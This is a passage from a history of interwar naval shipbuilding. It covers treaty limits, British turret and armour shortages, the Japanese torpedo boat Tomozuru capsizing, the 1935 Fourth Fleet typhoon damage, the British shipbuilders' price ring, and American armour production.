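Boilers were the exception and improved the most. Their makers could test them at full output on land, and the Admiralty had a research station for boilers and fuel at Haslar, near Portsmouth. Engineers there designed a superheater, which raises the temperature of steam after it leaves the water, so each pound of steam does more work. The boilermaker Babcock and Wilcox tested the superheater at its Renfrew works in time for the navy to install it in Nelson.

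No such facilities existed for turbines. In 1930 the navy fitted the destroyer Acheron with experimental machinery that used steam at 500 pounds per square inch and 750 degrees Fahrenheit. Her sister ships used 300 pounds and 625 degrees. Acheron burned a quarter less fuel for the same power, but her high-pressure turbine kept failing. The navy then sent her to the Mediterranean with the rest of her flotilla, far from the engineers who wanted to study her. The financial crisis then left no money to finish the trial.

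Kingcome was sure that tests on land would have fixed the turbine. Instead the experience made the navy cautious, and when its large rebuilding programme began in 1936, it chose steam at only 400 pounds and 700 degrees for its big ships. The American navy went further with high-pressure steam. The British had the idea and a ship to try it in, but lacked a test house and the money to correct the first faults.

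From 1927 the navy also tried a new shape of gear tooth from Vickers that could carry heavier loads. It worked in a repair ship but broke in cruisers and destroyers, and in 1935 a cruiser's gears failed completely during its trials. A rival design from Parsons did well in a destroyer in 1930 and became standard. Engineers could learn this from smaller ships, and battleships later benefited.

The drive to save weight also made British warships use more fuel at the moderate speeds at which they spent most of their time. Engineers designed the machinery to be most efficient at full power, because engines that saved fuel at cruising speed would have been heavier and bulkier. Kingcome blamed the Washington treaty for this choice. He also described the "extreme lengths" to which boiler designers went to save weight, such as curving the tubes in a way that let ships carry fewer spares.

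### Cruisers at the limit

Designers of 1920s cruisers had to fit as much as possible into 10,000 tons. Unlike with battleship studies, they could see the result at sea within a few years.

The American navy's first attempt was the Pensacola class, begun in 1926. It carried ten 8-inch guns, more than any British cruiser of the time. Its designers used welding to save weight, since welded plates can be joined edge to edge, without the overlaps or backing strips that riveting requires. The side armour was at most 4 inches thick and could not stop the shells of another 8-inch cruiser. Yet the ships came out at about 9,100 tons, roughly 900 below the limit. As with Nelson, the designers had saved more weight than they needed to and could have used the surplus for better protection.

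The Pensacolas also rolled badly. The designers had put the two larger turrets above the two smaller ones, which placed a great deal of weight high above the water. Shipyards later altered the ships to cure the rolling. The navy built only two ships of the class before moving on to a design with nine guns in three turrets and an extra deck in the forward part of the ship.

Designers in every navy therefore kept using most of their skills. They could estimate weights, design machinery, try out welding, and correct the faults of one cruiser class in the next, but they could not learn from this work how to make a 1,500-ton turret reliable.

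### Tomozuru

Japanese designers faced the same limits with a smaller fleet allowance, and their navy tried to make up for this by putting more weapons on each ship. For example, the navy doubled the planned air group of the carrier Ryūjō to 48 aircraft between laying her down in 1929 and launching her in 1931. The builders had to add a second hangar on top of the first, which left the narrow ship barely stable in rough seas, according to Old Tokyo.

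In 1931 the Japanese navy wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers but did not have the tonnage for them under the new London treaty. Ships of under 600 tons did not count toward the treaty limits, so the navy ordered the Chidori class of torpedo boats instead and asked for nearly the same fighting power. Each boat was to have three 5-inch guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. The designers used light alloys and welding to get the planned displacement down to 527 tons, according to *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru* in the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures.

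Shipbuilders are supposed to weigh steel, engines and equipment as they go aboard, so that they can track a ship's weight before she is finished. At the Maizuru yard, a test after Chidori's launch in April 1933 showed that she was 30 tons too heavy and that her centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. The higher a ship's centre of gravity, the less strongly the water pushes her back upright when she leans over. The yard reported that the boat was not stable enough, but the navy decided to wait for her trials.

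That autumn, when the crew turned Chidori's rudder 15 degrees at 28 knots, she immediately rolled more than 30 degrees. They called off the sharper turn planned next. The navy added bulges to her sides, and she then rolled 20 degrees in a 35-degree turn. She also passed a test in strong winds, and the navy accepted her in November.

Her sister Tomozuru was finished on 24 February 1934. In the early hours of 12 March she left the Sasebo area with two other boats to practise torpedo attacks. The weather worsened, and the commander stopped the exercise at 3:25. On the way back Tomozuru's radio fell off its desk, so her crew signalled with a lamp, which went dark at 4:12. Other ships found her floating upside down at one o'clock that afternoon. A hundred men died. Three escaped by themselves, and rescuers freed thirteen more after towing her into dock.

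She had carried all her torpedoes but little fuel or water, which would have added weight low in the hull. Her centre of gravity was more than 1.3 metres above the waterline, and the investigators thought she could not have recovered from a roll of 50 degrees. The waves also came at almost the same rhythm as her natural roll, so each one made her roll further.

The navy knew before the disaster that these boats were top-heavy. Calculations had suggested it, weighing had confirmed it, and the first trial had shown it dramatically. But the trials that led to Chidori's acceptance did not test a boat with nearly empty tanks in a following sea. The Failure Knowledge Database blames both the officers who demanded so many weapons and the designers who agreed. Although the treaty gave the officers a reason to overload a small ship, they could have asked for fewer guns.

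Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō led an inquiry, which reported on 2 April. The navy drew up a correction plan for each of its ships and reconsidered every design then under construction. Most of this work took place in 1934 and 1935, though Navypedia dates the full rebuilding of Tomozuru and her sisters to the second half of 1936. Shipyards gave these boats lighter guns, lowered the bridge by one level and added 98 tons of ballast. The boats now displaced 600 tons and could make only 28 knots.

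### The Fourth Fleet

Eighteen months after Tomozuru capsized, the navy discovered that many of its ships were also too weak. On 26 September 1935, during the year's main exercise, its Fourth Fleet ran into a typhoon about 250 miles off the north-east coast of Japan. The waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yūgiri, smashed another destroyer's bridge and damaged the carriers Ryūjō and Hōshō. The welded bow of the new cruiser Mogami shook violently enough to terrify her crew. The engineer Hideo Kobayashi writes in *The 4th Fleet incident* that every ship in the storm suffered some damage.

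Hatsuyuki and Yūgiri belonged to a class that had served for seven years without serious trouble. But in July 1935, after a fast run in heavy seas, the crew of their sister ship Murakumo had found slight wrinkles in her deck plates. An officer at Yokosuka concluded that the whole class was seriously weak and advised the navy to reconsider sending it on the exercise. His superior rejected the advice, fearing that it would embarrass the navy just before the exercise, and the navy strengthened only Murakumo.

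The wrinkles were an early stage of the same failure that later broke off the bows. When a ship lies between two waves, the crests lift its ends while its middle sags, which squeezes the deck. Repeated squeezing buckles the plates and turns the wrinkles into cracks, and the hull can break apart.

Designers everywhere calculated hull strength by assuming a wave as long as the ship and one-twentieth as high as it was long. In the typhoon the cruiser Nachi recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, a ratio of about one-tenth. Investigators then found from weather records that waves this steep were fairly common in typhoons near Japan. They calculated that a wave of this shape increased the stress in one of these destroyers by 45% amidships and 69% near the bow.

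The designers had also used thinner steel towards the ends of these ships to save weight, and the finished ships were considerably heavier than planned. Thinner steel near the bow does not matter in most ships because the stress there is low, but in these ships it was as high as in the middle. Checking the original calculations more carefully would not have been enough, because they were based on the wrong wave. The navy learned this only when its ships were caught in a storm, although it had already had a warning at sea with Murakumo.

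Kobayashi concludes that welding did not directly cause the damage, but investigators found that welded hulls were often weaker than expected because designers had used the method widely before they understood it. Shipyards went back to riveting the parts that mattered most to a ship's strength. This was sensible, but it added back some of the weight that welding had saved.

A second committee worked on the problem for five months and reported in April 1936. Shipyards stripped most of the plates and decks from many of the smaller ships. They lifted the bridges clear of the hulls and propped them on logs while they installed stronger steel. They finished most of this work by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938. According to Kobayashi, the strengthened ships had no more trouble of this kind.

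Kobayashi blames the treaties for pushing the Japanese navy to put too many weapons on too little hull. This fairly explains the motive, but these failures came more from the tonnage limits, and the navy's choices within them, than from the ban on battleships. Japan was building destroyers and cruisers throughout the period, so its designers had plenty of practice. It also helped that their mistakes showed up in smaller ships, shortly before the navy began to build the giant battleship Yamato.

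The Japanese navy kept both investigations secret, so the American navy had no way of knowing that Tomozuru had capsized in 1934 because she had too little weight low in her hull. In December 1944 a typhoon off the Philippines capsized three American destroyers and killed more than 700 men. The destroyers' captains had kept their fuel tanks nearly empty so that they could refuel, and had not filled them with seawater to lower the ships' centre of gravity.

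## Britain builds battleships again, 1936–1941

Britain laid the keels of King George V and Prince of Wales on 1 January 1937, the day after the holiday ended. By that summer it had laid down three more ships of the same class, Duke of York, Anson and Howe. None was ready when war broke out in September 1939, so Nelson and Rodney were still the navy's newest battleships. King George V commissioned in October 1940 and Prince of Wales in January 1941, according to Miller. The last of the five joined the fleet in the summer of 1942.

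### Choosing the guns

The Royal Navy had to order a battleship by mid-1936 to lay its keel at the start of 1937. According to Naval Gazing, the 12-inch guns and 23-knot speed of the 1933 studies were dropped. The Americans would not accept a 12-inch gun limit or a large cut in the 35,000-ton limit, though the British hoped until mid-1935 to lower it by a few thousand tons.

By late 1934 the designers were working on a version with 14-inch guns. They found that three four-gun turrets would weigh 1,200 tons less than four three-gun turrets, a saving of more than 3% of the ship's permitted displacement. But Britain had never built a four-gun battleship turret. In mid-1935 the navy compared slow and fast designs and chose a fast one. The ships might have to serve until the mid-1960s, and the other European naval powers were each building a pair of battleships that could make about 30 knots.

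Until October 1935 nobody knew what limit a new treaty would set on gun size. The navy could not wait much longer, because it had to design and test a new gun and its mountings, and a heavy mounting took about three years to make. In October designers began work on a turret for four 14-inch guns.

The London treaty of 1936 set a 14-inch limit on guns but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan refused to sign, which it did. Britain kept to 14-inch guns. According to The National Interest's *How Japan Sunk One of Britain's Most Powerful Warships*, the navy had already rejected a proposal for 15-inch guns in three-gun turrets and did not want the delay of a redesign. The choice also suited British diplomats, who had been arguing for smaller guns. Even if the government had changed its mind in 1936, it could not have had bigger turrets by 1940.

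NavWeaps calls the class arguably the weakest-armed battleships of the period from 1930 to 1946. This is a little harsh, since Germany's Scharnhorst and Gneisenau had 11-inch guns. The 14-inch gun was a good one, and it benefited from work the navy had done during the building halt. According to NavWeaps, it was based on an experimental 12-inch gun developed in the early 1930s to try out all-steel construction. Older heavy guns had layers of wire wound around the barrel, and leaving out the wire made the new gun lighter and stronger. The designers also returned to a lower muzzle velocity after the failure of Nelson's light, fast shell. The new gun was more accurate than Nelson's 16-inch gun, and its barrel lasted longer.

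Early in 1936 the designers raised the armoured deck by one level. This made the ship more stable when damaged and left less space above the armour for a small bomb to wreck. To offset the extra weight, they cut the second turret from four guns to two. According to NavWeaps, the two-gun turret had a revolving weight of 898 tons instead of 1,550, a saving of about 650 tons.

Nobody had designed a two-gun 14-inch turret, however, and designing one delayed the ships by nine months. The designers could have saved weight by giving up each ship's four seaplanes and catapult. By one estimate these took up as much weight as an extra turret, though Naval Gazing says the basis for that estimate is unclear. Later in the war, the navy replaced the aircraft with anti-aircraft guns.

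The finished ship could make 28 knots, five more than Nelson, and had 15 inches of side armour over the magazines instead of 14. It displaced about 37,000 tons, roughly 2,000 over the limit. The bow had to be low because the navy wanted the forward guns to be able to fire straight ahead at zero elevation, and as a result it took a lot of water in rough seas. The torpedo protection was only 13 feet deep, and an explosion could vent upwards into the ship.

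### Weir's survey and the shortage of skilled workers

The Admiralty ordered one ship from each of the five private yards that could still build a battleship. The first two orders went to Vickers-Armstrong on the Tyne and Cammell Laird at Birkenhead, the two places that had built Nelson and Rodney. Miller writes that Cammell Laird was short of orders and that John Brown was still busy with the liner Queen Mary, so experience does not seem to have decided the choice.

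At the end of 1935 the government promoted Lord Weir from secret adviser on supply to full member of the Cabinet committee overseeing rearmament. In March 1936 he described the state of each industry to the committee. Shipyards had few empty slipways and were close to the limit of their skilled labour. Alloy steel makers were very busy, and machine tool makers could not find enough workers to increase output. But locomotive works had a lot of spare capacity, and heavy general engineering had some.

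Weir told the committee that the "most serious bottleneck was the shortage of skilled labour". He expected the shortage to be worst in precision work such as naval guns and mountings, and he doubted that industry could complete the rearmament programme in the planned five years.

Britain was short of skilled workers despite high unemployment. *British War Production*, the official history (Postan, 1952), reports that more than 1.5 million people were still unemployed at the end of 1937, including some engineering workers. Firms had taken on apprentices only when orders arrived, and apprentices needed years to learn the work, so a boy hired in 1936 could do little to relieve a shortage in 1938.

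Weir wanted "semi-war" conditions, in which the government would organise industry for rearmament, but ministers refused because they did not want to disturb normal business. Postan writes that when they agreed in 1936 to speed up the naval programme, they ruled out emergency labour measures and any undue diversion of shipbuilding from its usual work. The Cabinet kept to this policy until March 1938.

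Meanwhile, merchant orders recovered. The warship yards doubted that rearmament would last, so they accepted as many merchant orders as they could, which spread their skilled workers more thinly. Some merchant yards still had too little work to justify training more apprentices.

In July 1937 a committee of shipbuilders and officials found that merchant yards had plenty of empty berths but not enough workers to use them. It advised against reopening the yards that Lithgow's company had closed, because any extra workers would be more useful in yards that were already open. The loss of the closed yards' slipways therefore mattered less to the navy than the loss of the workers they might have trained.

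Design offices were under pressure too. Vickers-Armstrong was the navy's only maker of heavy turrets, but its designers also had to work for the army, which needed tanks. In 1937 its managing director, Charles Craven, put much of the design department at the joint disposal of the navy's Controller, Vice-Admiral Reginald Henderson, and the War Office's head of munitions production.

### Armour for five ships

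Papers Past's *New Battleships* reported that in October 1936 the government was ordering 20,000 tons of armour for the first two ships, at a cost of £6 million. At that rate, five ships would need about 50,000 tons, less than Britain's armour makers could once produce in a year.

That summer the Admiralty had asked Beardmore to double its armour capacity to 9,000 tons a year. This would cut the time the works needed to make the armour for a single ship from more than two years to about thirteen months. The other two armour makers were expanding as well.

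The Treasury offered Lithgow, who now controlled Beardmore, an interest-free loan to pay for the extension. He turned it down and demanded that the state pay the full cost, because he thought the plant would have little or no commercial value by 1940. The Treasury agreed and also let him use the new plant for other customers. By the end of 1936 the work on armour and Beardmore's other military plant had cost the Treasury £143,580. Re-equipping the company eventually cost nearly £800,000, about three times what the Admiralty had paid four armour firms in 1925 to keep their plant and staff ready. A larger retainer would not necessarily have been cheaper, because some of the later spending went on guns and army weapons, and old plant would have needed replacing anyway.

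The retainer had also been meant to cover a shorter wait. In November 1926 Charles Ammon, a Labour member of Parliament, asked whether the Admiralty was getting armour makers to keep their plant and technical staff until 1931, when heavy ships might be built again. Bridgeman replied that "the necessary steps have been completed", according to Hansard (1926). The London treaty then extended the wait by almost six years.

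The expansion came too late to prevent delays. Shipyards warned that they did not have enough armour to finish their ships, and the Admiralty sent them instructions for storing the ships until the missing parts arrived.

In 1936 the Cabinet committee thought it would be "very bad policy to buy finished munitions from abroad", but Britain later bought some in Czechoslovakia. According to Auckland Star's *British Purchases?* (1939), the Ministry of Supply denied in August 1939 that it knew of any orders placed with the Škoda works, but admitted to small armament contracts made about eighteen months earlier with two other Czech firms. Some deliveries arrived after Germany occupied Czechoslovakia. The ministry did not say what it had bought, so its statement does not show whether the contracts included armour plate for ships.

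### Waiting for guns and turrets

Vickers-Armstrong made 39 of the new 14-inch guns, Woolwich 24 and Beardmore 15, according to NavWeaps. The five ships carried 50 of these 78 guns.

The battleships competed with the rest of the fleet for the same workshops. In March 1937 Weir told the committee that the navy would need at least 450 guns and mountings by 1940, because it was also rearming old ships. Beardmore had received a quarter of the whole order for naval and anti-aircraft guns. By September its deliveries were so late that the committee expected them to delay the programme by at least six months. The committee sent Weir to discuss the problem with Lithgow, who was by then spending five days a week at the works.

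In October Henderson told the supply planners that, however many slipways were available, the navy could not fully arm the ships it planned to build before the end of 1940. Naval Gazing estimates that Britain had enough assembly pits to build 16-inch turrets for only about two battleships a year. It attributes this limit to the Washington treaty, because private firms could not afford to maintain turret-making plant without orders, but says this is partly a guess.

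If the same limit applied to the 14-inch turrets, the fifth ship would have been ready about two years after the first, King George V. It joined the fleet a little less than two years after King George V did. This fits the explanation well, though the war also changed the order in which yards did their work.

The government's planners had identified guns, mountings and armour as serious problems in 1932 and 1933. Miller blames the Cabinet for failing to spend money on them before rearmament began. According to Postan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer opposed a larger naval programme late in 1937 partly because it would exceed industry's capacity.

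### Building times in 1912 and 1937

The battleship King George V took 45 months to build, from laying down in January 1937 to commissioning in October 1940. Queen Elizabeth had taken 26 months, from October 1912 to December 1914.

Some of the extra nineteen months came from the turrets. The late change to a two-gun turret caused a nine-month delay, and the Admiralty had to extend the contracts for the class by almost six months beyond their original deadline in 1940. These delays may overlap, so they cannot be added together. They happened even though the turret designers began work in October 1935, fifteen months ahead of the hull and five years before the ship commissioned.

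In 1912 three British firms made heavy mountings, and the two-gun turrets for Queen Elizabeth followed a long line of similar ones. In 1937 only one firm made them, and the turrets for King George V were a completely new type. King George V was also larger and more complicated than Queen Elizabeth. The First World War began while Queen Elizabeth was being fitted out, so there was good reason to finish her quickly.

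Nelson, laid down at the end of 1922, took about four and a half years to enter service, even longer than King George V. The industry still had most of its armour and gun makers then, but the navy was in no hurry for the ship. A long building time therefore does not by itself show that shipbuilders had lost their skills during the halt. The delays to turrets and armour are better evidence, because the navy badly wanted the later ships and could not get the parts.

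### How the four-gun turret worked

Each turret sat on a trunk that ran down through the ship to the shell rooms and the magazines below them. The trunk turned with the guns, so the crew had to move ammunition into it from storerooms that were fixed to the hull.

In the shell room of a four-gun turret, a ring with sixteen trays surrounded the trunk. The crew locked the ring to the ship and pushed shells onto it from the surrounding storerooms. They then locked it to the trunk and loaded four shells at a time into the hoist, one for each gun. Propellant charges entered the hoist from a separate room below.

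One hoist lifted shells and charges together to a chamber under the guns, where machinery moved them sideways into line with each gun. A second hoist then carried them up to the breech. The first hoist took 26 seconds, the sideways movement 17 and the second hoist 30. The stages could overlap, so a gun could in theory fire every 30 seconds.

Doors at each stage kept the flash of an explosion from reaching the magazines, and mechanical interlocks stopped the crew from moving on before the right doors had closed. The mounting had more than 3,000 working parts. According to NavWeaps, the designers may have taken the flash precautions too far.

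The shell ring was a particular weakness. Its drive let it rise or fall by an inch relative to the turret, but it was not flexible enough when the hull twisted in waves or sharp turns, and the ring could jam.

### The turrets in battle

Prince of Wales first fought on 24 May 1941, three days after her captain reported her ready for service. She and the battlecruiser Hood intercepted the German battleship Bismarck and the cruiser Prinz Eugen near Iceland. Vickers-Armstrong staff were still aboard, trying to fix her turrets.

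Captain John Leach wrote that even before the battle he had thought it practically certain that mechanical "teething troubles" would keep the main guns from firing at their full rate. He had only just felt able to report that the ship was reasonably fit for operations. The London Gazette (1947) printed his explanation in the despatch of Admiral John Tovey, who commanded the Home Fleet.

Both sides opened fire at 5:53 a.m., at a range of about 25,000 yards. Hood blew up about seven minutes later. The Germans then turned their guns on Prince of Wales and hit her with four 15-inch shells and three smaller ones. One of her four-gun turrets jammed, and Leach broke off the action at 6:13. He gave the loss of Hood, the state of his guns and the inexperience of his crew as reasons.

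Prince of Wales fired 55 of a possible 74 shells, according to NavWeaps. Tovey still thought she had started well for such a new ship. Her sixth salvo fell on both sides of the target, and Naval Gazing credits her with a critical hit on Bismarck.

King George V and Rodney caught Bismarck on 27 May. King George V fired well for half an hour, at up to 1.7 salvos a minute, and then her turrets began to fail. The forward turret had fired about 23 rounds from each gun when its fixed and revolving parts jammed in the shell room, putting it out of action for 30 minutes. Crew mistakes stopped the rear turret for seven minutes. Jams also disabled five of the ship's ten guns until after the battle. She fired 339 shells, about 34 per gun, while Rodney fired 380, about 42 per gun.

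Tovey wrote afterwards that the navy had little experience of how reliable the turrets were. It had given only one turret in King George V a prolonged firing test. Even the planned 25 rounds per gun would not have revealed many of the faults.

The navy then modified the interlocks, improved the drains and made the turrets more watertight. Duke of York fought the Scharnhorst off northern Norway in December 1943 and shot very accurately. During the later part of the battle, 21 of her 25 broadsides straddled the target. But her guns fired only 446 of a possible 687 shells, or about 65%. At one point the ship lurched as the crew was loading shells into the rear turret's hoist. The shells slid too far and stuck out of their cages, and three guns could not fire for fifteen minutes.

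In July 1945, faulty doors and interlocks still prevented King George V from firing 15 of the 100 shells planned for one bombardment of Japan.

### Lost expertise, haste or complexity?

The obvious explanation for the faults is that Britain had lost the skill of building turrets. After more than ten years without a battleship order, designers had to create a new type of turret, and according to Naval Gazing, overwork probably contributed to the faults. NavWeaps also notes that Rodney's older turrets were more reliable against Bismarck than the new ones.

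But by then the navy had been fixing Rodney's turrets for more than a decade, and Nelson's had broken down within 16 rounds per gun in the 1934 test. King George V's forward turret fired about 23 rounds per gun before it jammed, less than eight months after the ship commissioned. The comparison is rough because a test, unlike a battle, ends at a set point. Still, Nelson's turrets were not obviously better than King George V's when new, even though Britain designed them while its turret makers were in regular practice.

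The designers gave the new turrets the kind of vertical rollers that had cured an early fault in Nelson's. But the navy did not apply the other obvious lesson from Nelson, to test every turret with prolonged firing before relying on it.

Much of the trouble came from the complexity of the new turrets, which combined four guns with a large number of doors and interlocks. Some problems continued until the end of the war, too long to be called teething troubles. The navy found so many of the faults in battle because it had rushed Prince of Wales into service. In wartime, it could not spare the ship for months of testing.

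The building holiday probably did its damage mainly by causing this haste. Normally, a navy could send one class to sea and correct its faults in the next. Britain needed to replace so many old ships at once that all five battleships were under construction more than three years before the first was finished. On land, designers could easily miss the shell ring's problem with a twisting hull, and by the time it appeared at sea, Britain had already built the same machinery for the other ships.

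### Lion and Vanguard

Japan's refusal to sign the 1936 treaty allowed Britain to use 16-inch guns in its next class, the Lion class, which was to have nine of them in three turrets. The British also wanted to raise the tonnage limit to 40,000, but the Americans had already authorised ships of 45,000 tons and offered a choice between that limit and none at all. According to Naval Gazing, Britain reluctantly accepted 45,000 tons but kept its own design at about 40,000 because a larger ship would not fit in the Royal Dockyards.

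The navy ordered Lion and Temeraire in February 1939 and laid them down a few months later. It ordered Conqueror and Thunderer in August but never laid them down. Work on the first two continued on and off until May 1940, when the government suspended it for the rest of the war. By late 1941 the navy wanted to add more fuel, more anti-aircraft guns and a higher bow to the design. But it needed smaller ships more urgently, especially light aircraft carriers, and it completed none of the four battleships.

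Even without the war, Lion could not have been ready before 1943. In early 1939 the Admiralty wanted still more battleships in case it had to fight Germany and Japan at once, but the turret pits were already a bottleneck. It had four two-gun 15-inch turrets left over from the conversion of Courageous and Glorious, so it decided to build a new battleship around them.

The result was Vanguard, which sailors called "the battleship with her great-aunt's teeth" because of her old guns. The navy planned to order her in August 1940 and have her in service by early 1944. Reusing the turrets removed one cause of delay, but the yard still needed steel and workers, and the navy kept changing the design as it learned from the war. Vanguard was not launched until late 1944 and was completed in 1946, after the fighting had ended.

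### What the price ring cost

The warship builders' secret ring continued to fix prices during rearmament. Miller reproduces the ring's figures for an aircraft carrier in 1935. Eight firms estimated their costs for the ship, which averaged about £1.8 million. Cammell Laird's estimate of £1,938,000 was the highest, but it was that firm's turn to win. It bid £2,050,975, and the others agreed to bid more.

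Fairfield had the lowest estimate, £1,730,000. With 10% added for profit, its price would have been £1,903,000. On these figures the ring cost the navy about £148,000 extra, or nearly 8% of Fairfield's price. Much of that money covered Cammell Laird's higher building costs, since its profit would have been only about 6%.

Profits rose once the orders arrived. In 1937 the firms' margins on Admiralty work appear to have exceeded 30%, about three times the typical margin before 1936. On a ship that cost £1 million to build, a profit of 30% instead of 10% would have added £200,000 to the price. The ring's rota did not cover battleships because they were too few and too politically important, so the builders may not have earned the same margin on the King George V class.

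The Admiralty relied on competitive bids to keep prices down. In 1936 E. C. Jubb, its Director of Navy Contracts, was confident the system was working. In November 1940 he questioned the overheads John Brown had charged for a small bombardment ship, and the following February the Admiralty asked all the firms in the ring to admit its accountants.

Captain Crease, a naval officer who had helped run the ring since the 1920s, worried about what they would find. The first two groups of Hunt-class escort destroyers had earned profits of 35.4% and 33.7%. He suggested asking the Admiralty to look at the third and fourth groups, which had earned much less.

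Cammell Laird wanted to show the accountants every contract since Rodney. It calculated that its average profit on them was only 12.5%, because it had lost money on some of the earlier ships. The firm had an obvious interest in this calculation, but its argument has some merit. The navy had paid very little to keep the shipyards ready during the halt, and some of the high prices of rearmament made up for those years. Crease opposed including the older contracts because their records would also have exposed the rotas.

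The ring's control over prices ended in 1941. The next year Swan Hunter asked for a 10% profit on a floating dock, Jubb offered 6%, and they settled on 7%. Parliament never investigated the ring, and the firms did not have to repay the money.

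## Other navies build battleships again, 1932–1942

Five other navies went back to building capital ships between the wars, after gaps of about thirteen to nineteen years. The treaties had stopped the United States and Japan, as they had stopped Britain. France and Italy had stopped during the First World War, and for years did not use the exceptions the Washington treaty gave them. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany. These navies differed in how much money they had, how urgently they wanted ships and how much they relied on state factories. Comparing them helps to separate the effects of a long gap from problems specific to Britain.

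### American shipyards before the battleships

According to *Ship Shaping* (Carroll, 2024), only six of the 54 American shipyards founded to meet First World War demand remained active between the wars, and half of the older yards closed or stopped building new ships. These figures come from Thomas Heinrich's *Warship Builders* (2020), an industrial history of American naval shipbuilding. In 1933 Rear Admiral Emory Land, the navy's Chief Constructor, thought the private yards were at "starvation point".

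Bethlehem Steel, New York Shipbuilding and Newport News were the three private American companies that could still build large warships. In the late 1920s they secretly coordinated their bids for a class of heavy cruisers so that each would get at least one. They made profits of 25, 35 and 37% of the contract price, according to Drent's review of *Warship Builders*. In 1930 the other two bid high so that Newport News could win the contract for the carrier Ranger, on which it made 23%. The British ring was losing money on some of its destroyers in those years, so the American navy was unknowingly paying far more than the British to keep its yards in business. Drent sees some benefit in the collusion, because each yard came to specialise. Newport News went on to build the three carriers of the Yorktown class and nine of the 24 Essex-class carriers of the Second World War.

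The ring could only share out existing orders. A trade article from 1933, *Prompt Action in Naval Shipbuilding Will Stimulate Merchant Construction*, reported that employment in American shipbuilding was at its lowest since the war. In 1932 naval officers had suggested building warships to relieve unemployment, but President Hoover's administration refused. Land and Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, had more success with Franklin Roosevelt. In June 1933 Roosevelt set aside $238 million of public works money for 32 warships, including two carriers and 22 destroyers. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 authorised another carrier, 65 destroyers and 30 submarines, and assigned construction of about half of the ships to the government's navy yards.

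Stobo's *The New Deal Yard, 1933–1937* (2004) shows the effect on one of these yards, in Brooklyn. The yard employed 3,538 people in March 1933 and 7,629 in June 1937, when it won its first battleship order since before the halt. In the years between, it worked on cruisers, destroyers, gunboats and repairs.

Labourers were easy to find. In one week of February 1935, 15,000 men applied for jobs as helpers. Skilled workers were harder to find, partly because of the government's hiring rules. The yard took eight months to draw up a list of qualified machinists, and the rules then limited how long it could keep the 128 men it had trained in the meantime. In October 1935 the civil service raised the maximum hiring age from 45 to 55 for shipfitters and for loftsmen, who draw a ship's lines at full size. This let the yards take back men who had been in their late thirties or early forties when the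 battleship orders stopped.

Even a growing yard could lose most of its workers in one trade during a gap between ships. In June 1935 the Brooklyn yard had almost no work for its electricians because none of its ships was ready for wiring, so it laid off about three-quarters of them. It had work for only two-thirds of those who remained, but the managers thought them too skilled to lose, so they put a third on leave each week in rotation.

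Drafting improved in a similar way. Brooklyn had opened a central drafting office in 1929, which drew working plans for cruisers and then for dozens of destroyers. In 1937 the navy merged the office into the yard and had Brooklyn draw the plans for both new battleships, except for the turrets, which it assigned to the Philadelphia Navy Yard. There were still too few drafters, so the navy raised their maximum hiring age to 60.

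The private companies bid for one of the two ships in June 1937, but their prices were so far above the navy yards' estimates that the navy gave North Carolina to Brooklyn and Washington to Philadelphia. The navy could build both ships itself because its yards had slipways big enough for a battleship, an option the British Admiralty lacked.

### One man at Homestead

American armour making had shrunk much further than shipbuilding. Three companies could make battleship armour: Midvale, Bethlehem and Carnegie-Illinois, a subsidiary of US Steel. None of them received a contract for it between 1922 and 1938, according to the official history by Rowland and Boyd, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*. The industry had kept only one of the leading experts in mill techniques, at Carnegie-Illinois's Homestead plant. In 1939 the country could make 75 million tons of steel a year but only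 19,380 tons of armour. Armour made up almost a third of a battleship's weight, so this was enough for fewer than two 35,000-ton battleships a year, with nothing left for cruisers.

A 17-inch armor plate could weigh more than 130 tons. It needed a face hard enough to break up a shell and a back tough enough not to shatter. Making one took six to nine months, and a few minutes of carelessness could ruin it.

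The Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the navy's weapons and armour, began work on this problem in 1933, five years before the first contract. It had the three companies make experimental plates 5 to 18 inches thick. Many failed when the navy fired shells at them, and the makers changed their alloys and heat treatment. The bureau also obtained two samples of German plate from Krupp through Carnegie-Illinois. From August 1938 a committee brought the companies' metallurgists together to discuss methods they had kept secret from each other. Even so, the first 17-inch plates, delivered in 1941, were below standard, and for a while about 15% of the armour tested failed. Rowland and Boyd think the results would have been worse without the experiments of the early 1930s.

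The navy also owned an unfinished armour plant in South Charleston, West Virginia, whose promised jobs had disappeared in 1922. Local property dealers and some members of Congress had long pressed the navy to sell it, but keeping it turned out to be a bargain. By July 1940 the navy had restored the plant for $1,355,000 and leased it to Carnegie-Illinois, which got the use of the largest forging press in the country.

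The government's idle factory in Charleston may have been useful even before it reopened. A law of 1936 set minimum wages and maximum hours for government contracts, and the big steel companies responded by refusing to bid for naval steel. In March 1937 the Manawatu Standard (1937), a New Zealand newspaper, reported fears that this would delay the two battleships. The companies gave in at about that time. Stobo suggests they may have done so because the government was talking about reopening the factory.

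Private American companies were as reluctant to buy armour plant as Lithgow had been in Britain. The Vinson-Trammell Act limited their profits, at one stage to 8%, and the Treasury made them spread the cost of new equipment over its normal life. A company could therefore still be writing off a press years after the last battleship order. Rear Admiral William Furlong, who ran the Bureau of Ordnance, spent more than two years trying to change these rules. By August 1940 none of the armour companies had finished a contract. In October Congress let them write off new defence plant within five years and replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits. The government also paid for much of the equipment, including $10 million of it at Midvale, where the company spent a little over $1 million.

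By early 1943 the three companies could make 15,700 tons of armour a month, almost ten times the 1939 rate. Rowland and Boyd write that the feared bottleneck never developed. They were naval officers writing their own bureau's history, which they admit is not free of prejudice. But American battleships were built quickly, with the four ships of the class after North Carolina taking between 29 and 34 months each.

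The United States also resumed building battleships more gradually than Britain. It began two in 1937–38 and four more in 1939–40, whereas Britain began five in 1937 alone. American makers could produce 19,380 tons of armour a year, which would have been just about enough for the first two ships. They needed much more capacity only when Congress ordered a far larger fleet in 1940, and by then they had been relearning how to make armour for several years.

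### High-pressure steam

American engineers made the boldest use of technology that had advanced during the halt. Power stations had been moving to steam at higher pressures and temperatures, which got more work from the same fuel. In the 1930s the American navy adopted steam at about 600 pounds per square inch and 850 degrees Fahrenheit. Britain, after its trouble with the destroyer Acheron, settled for lower pressures and temperatures in its big ships.

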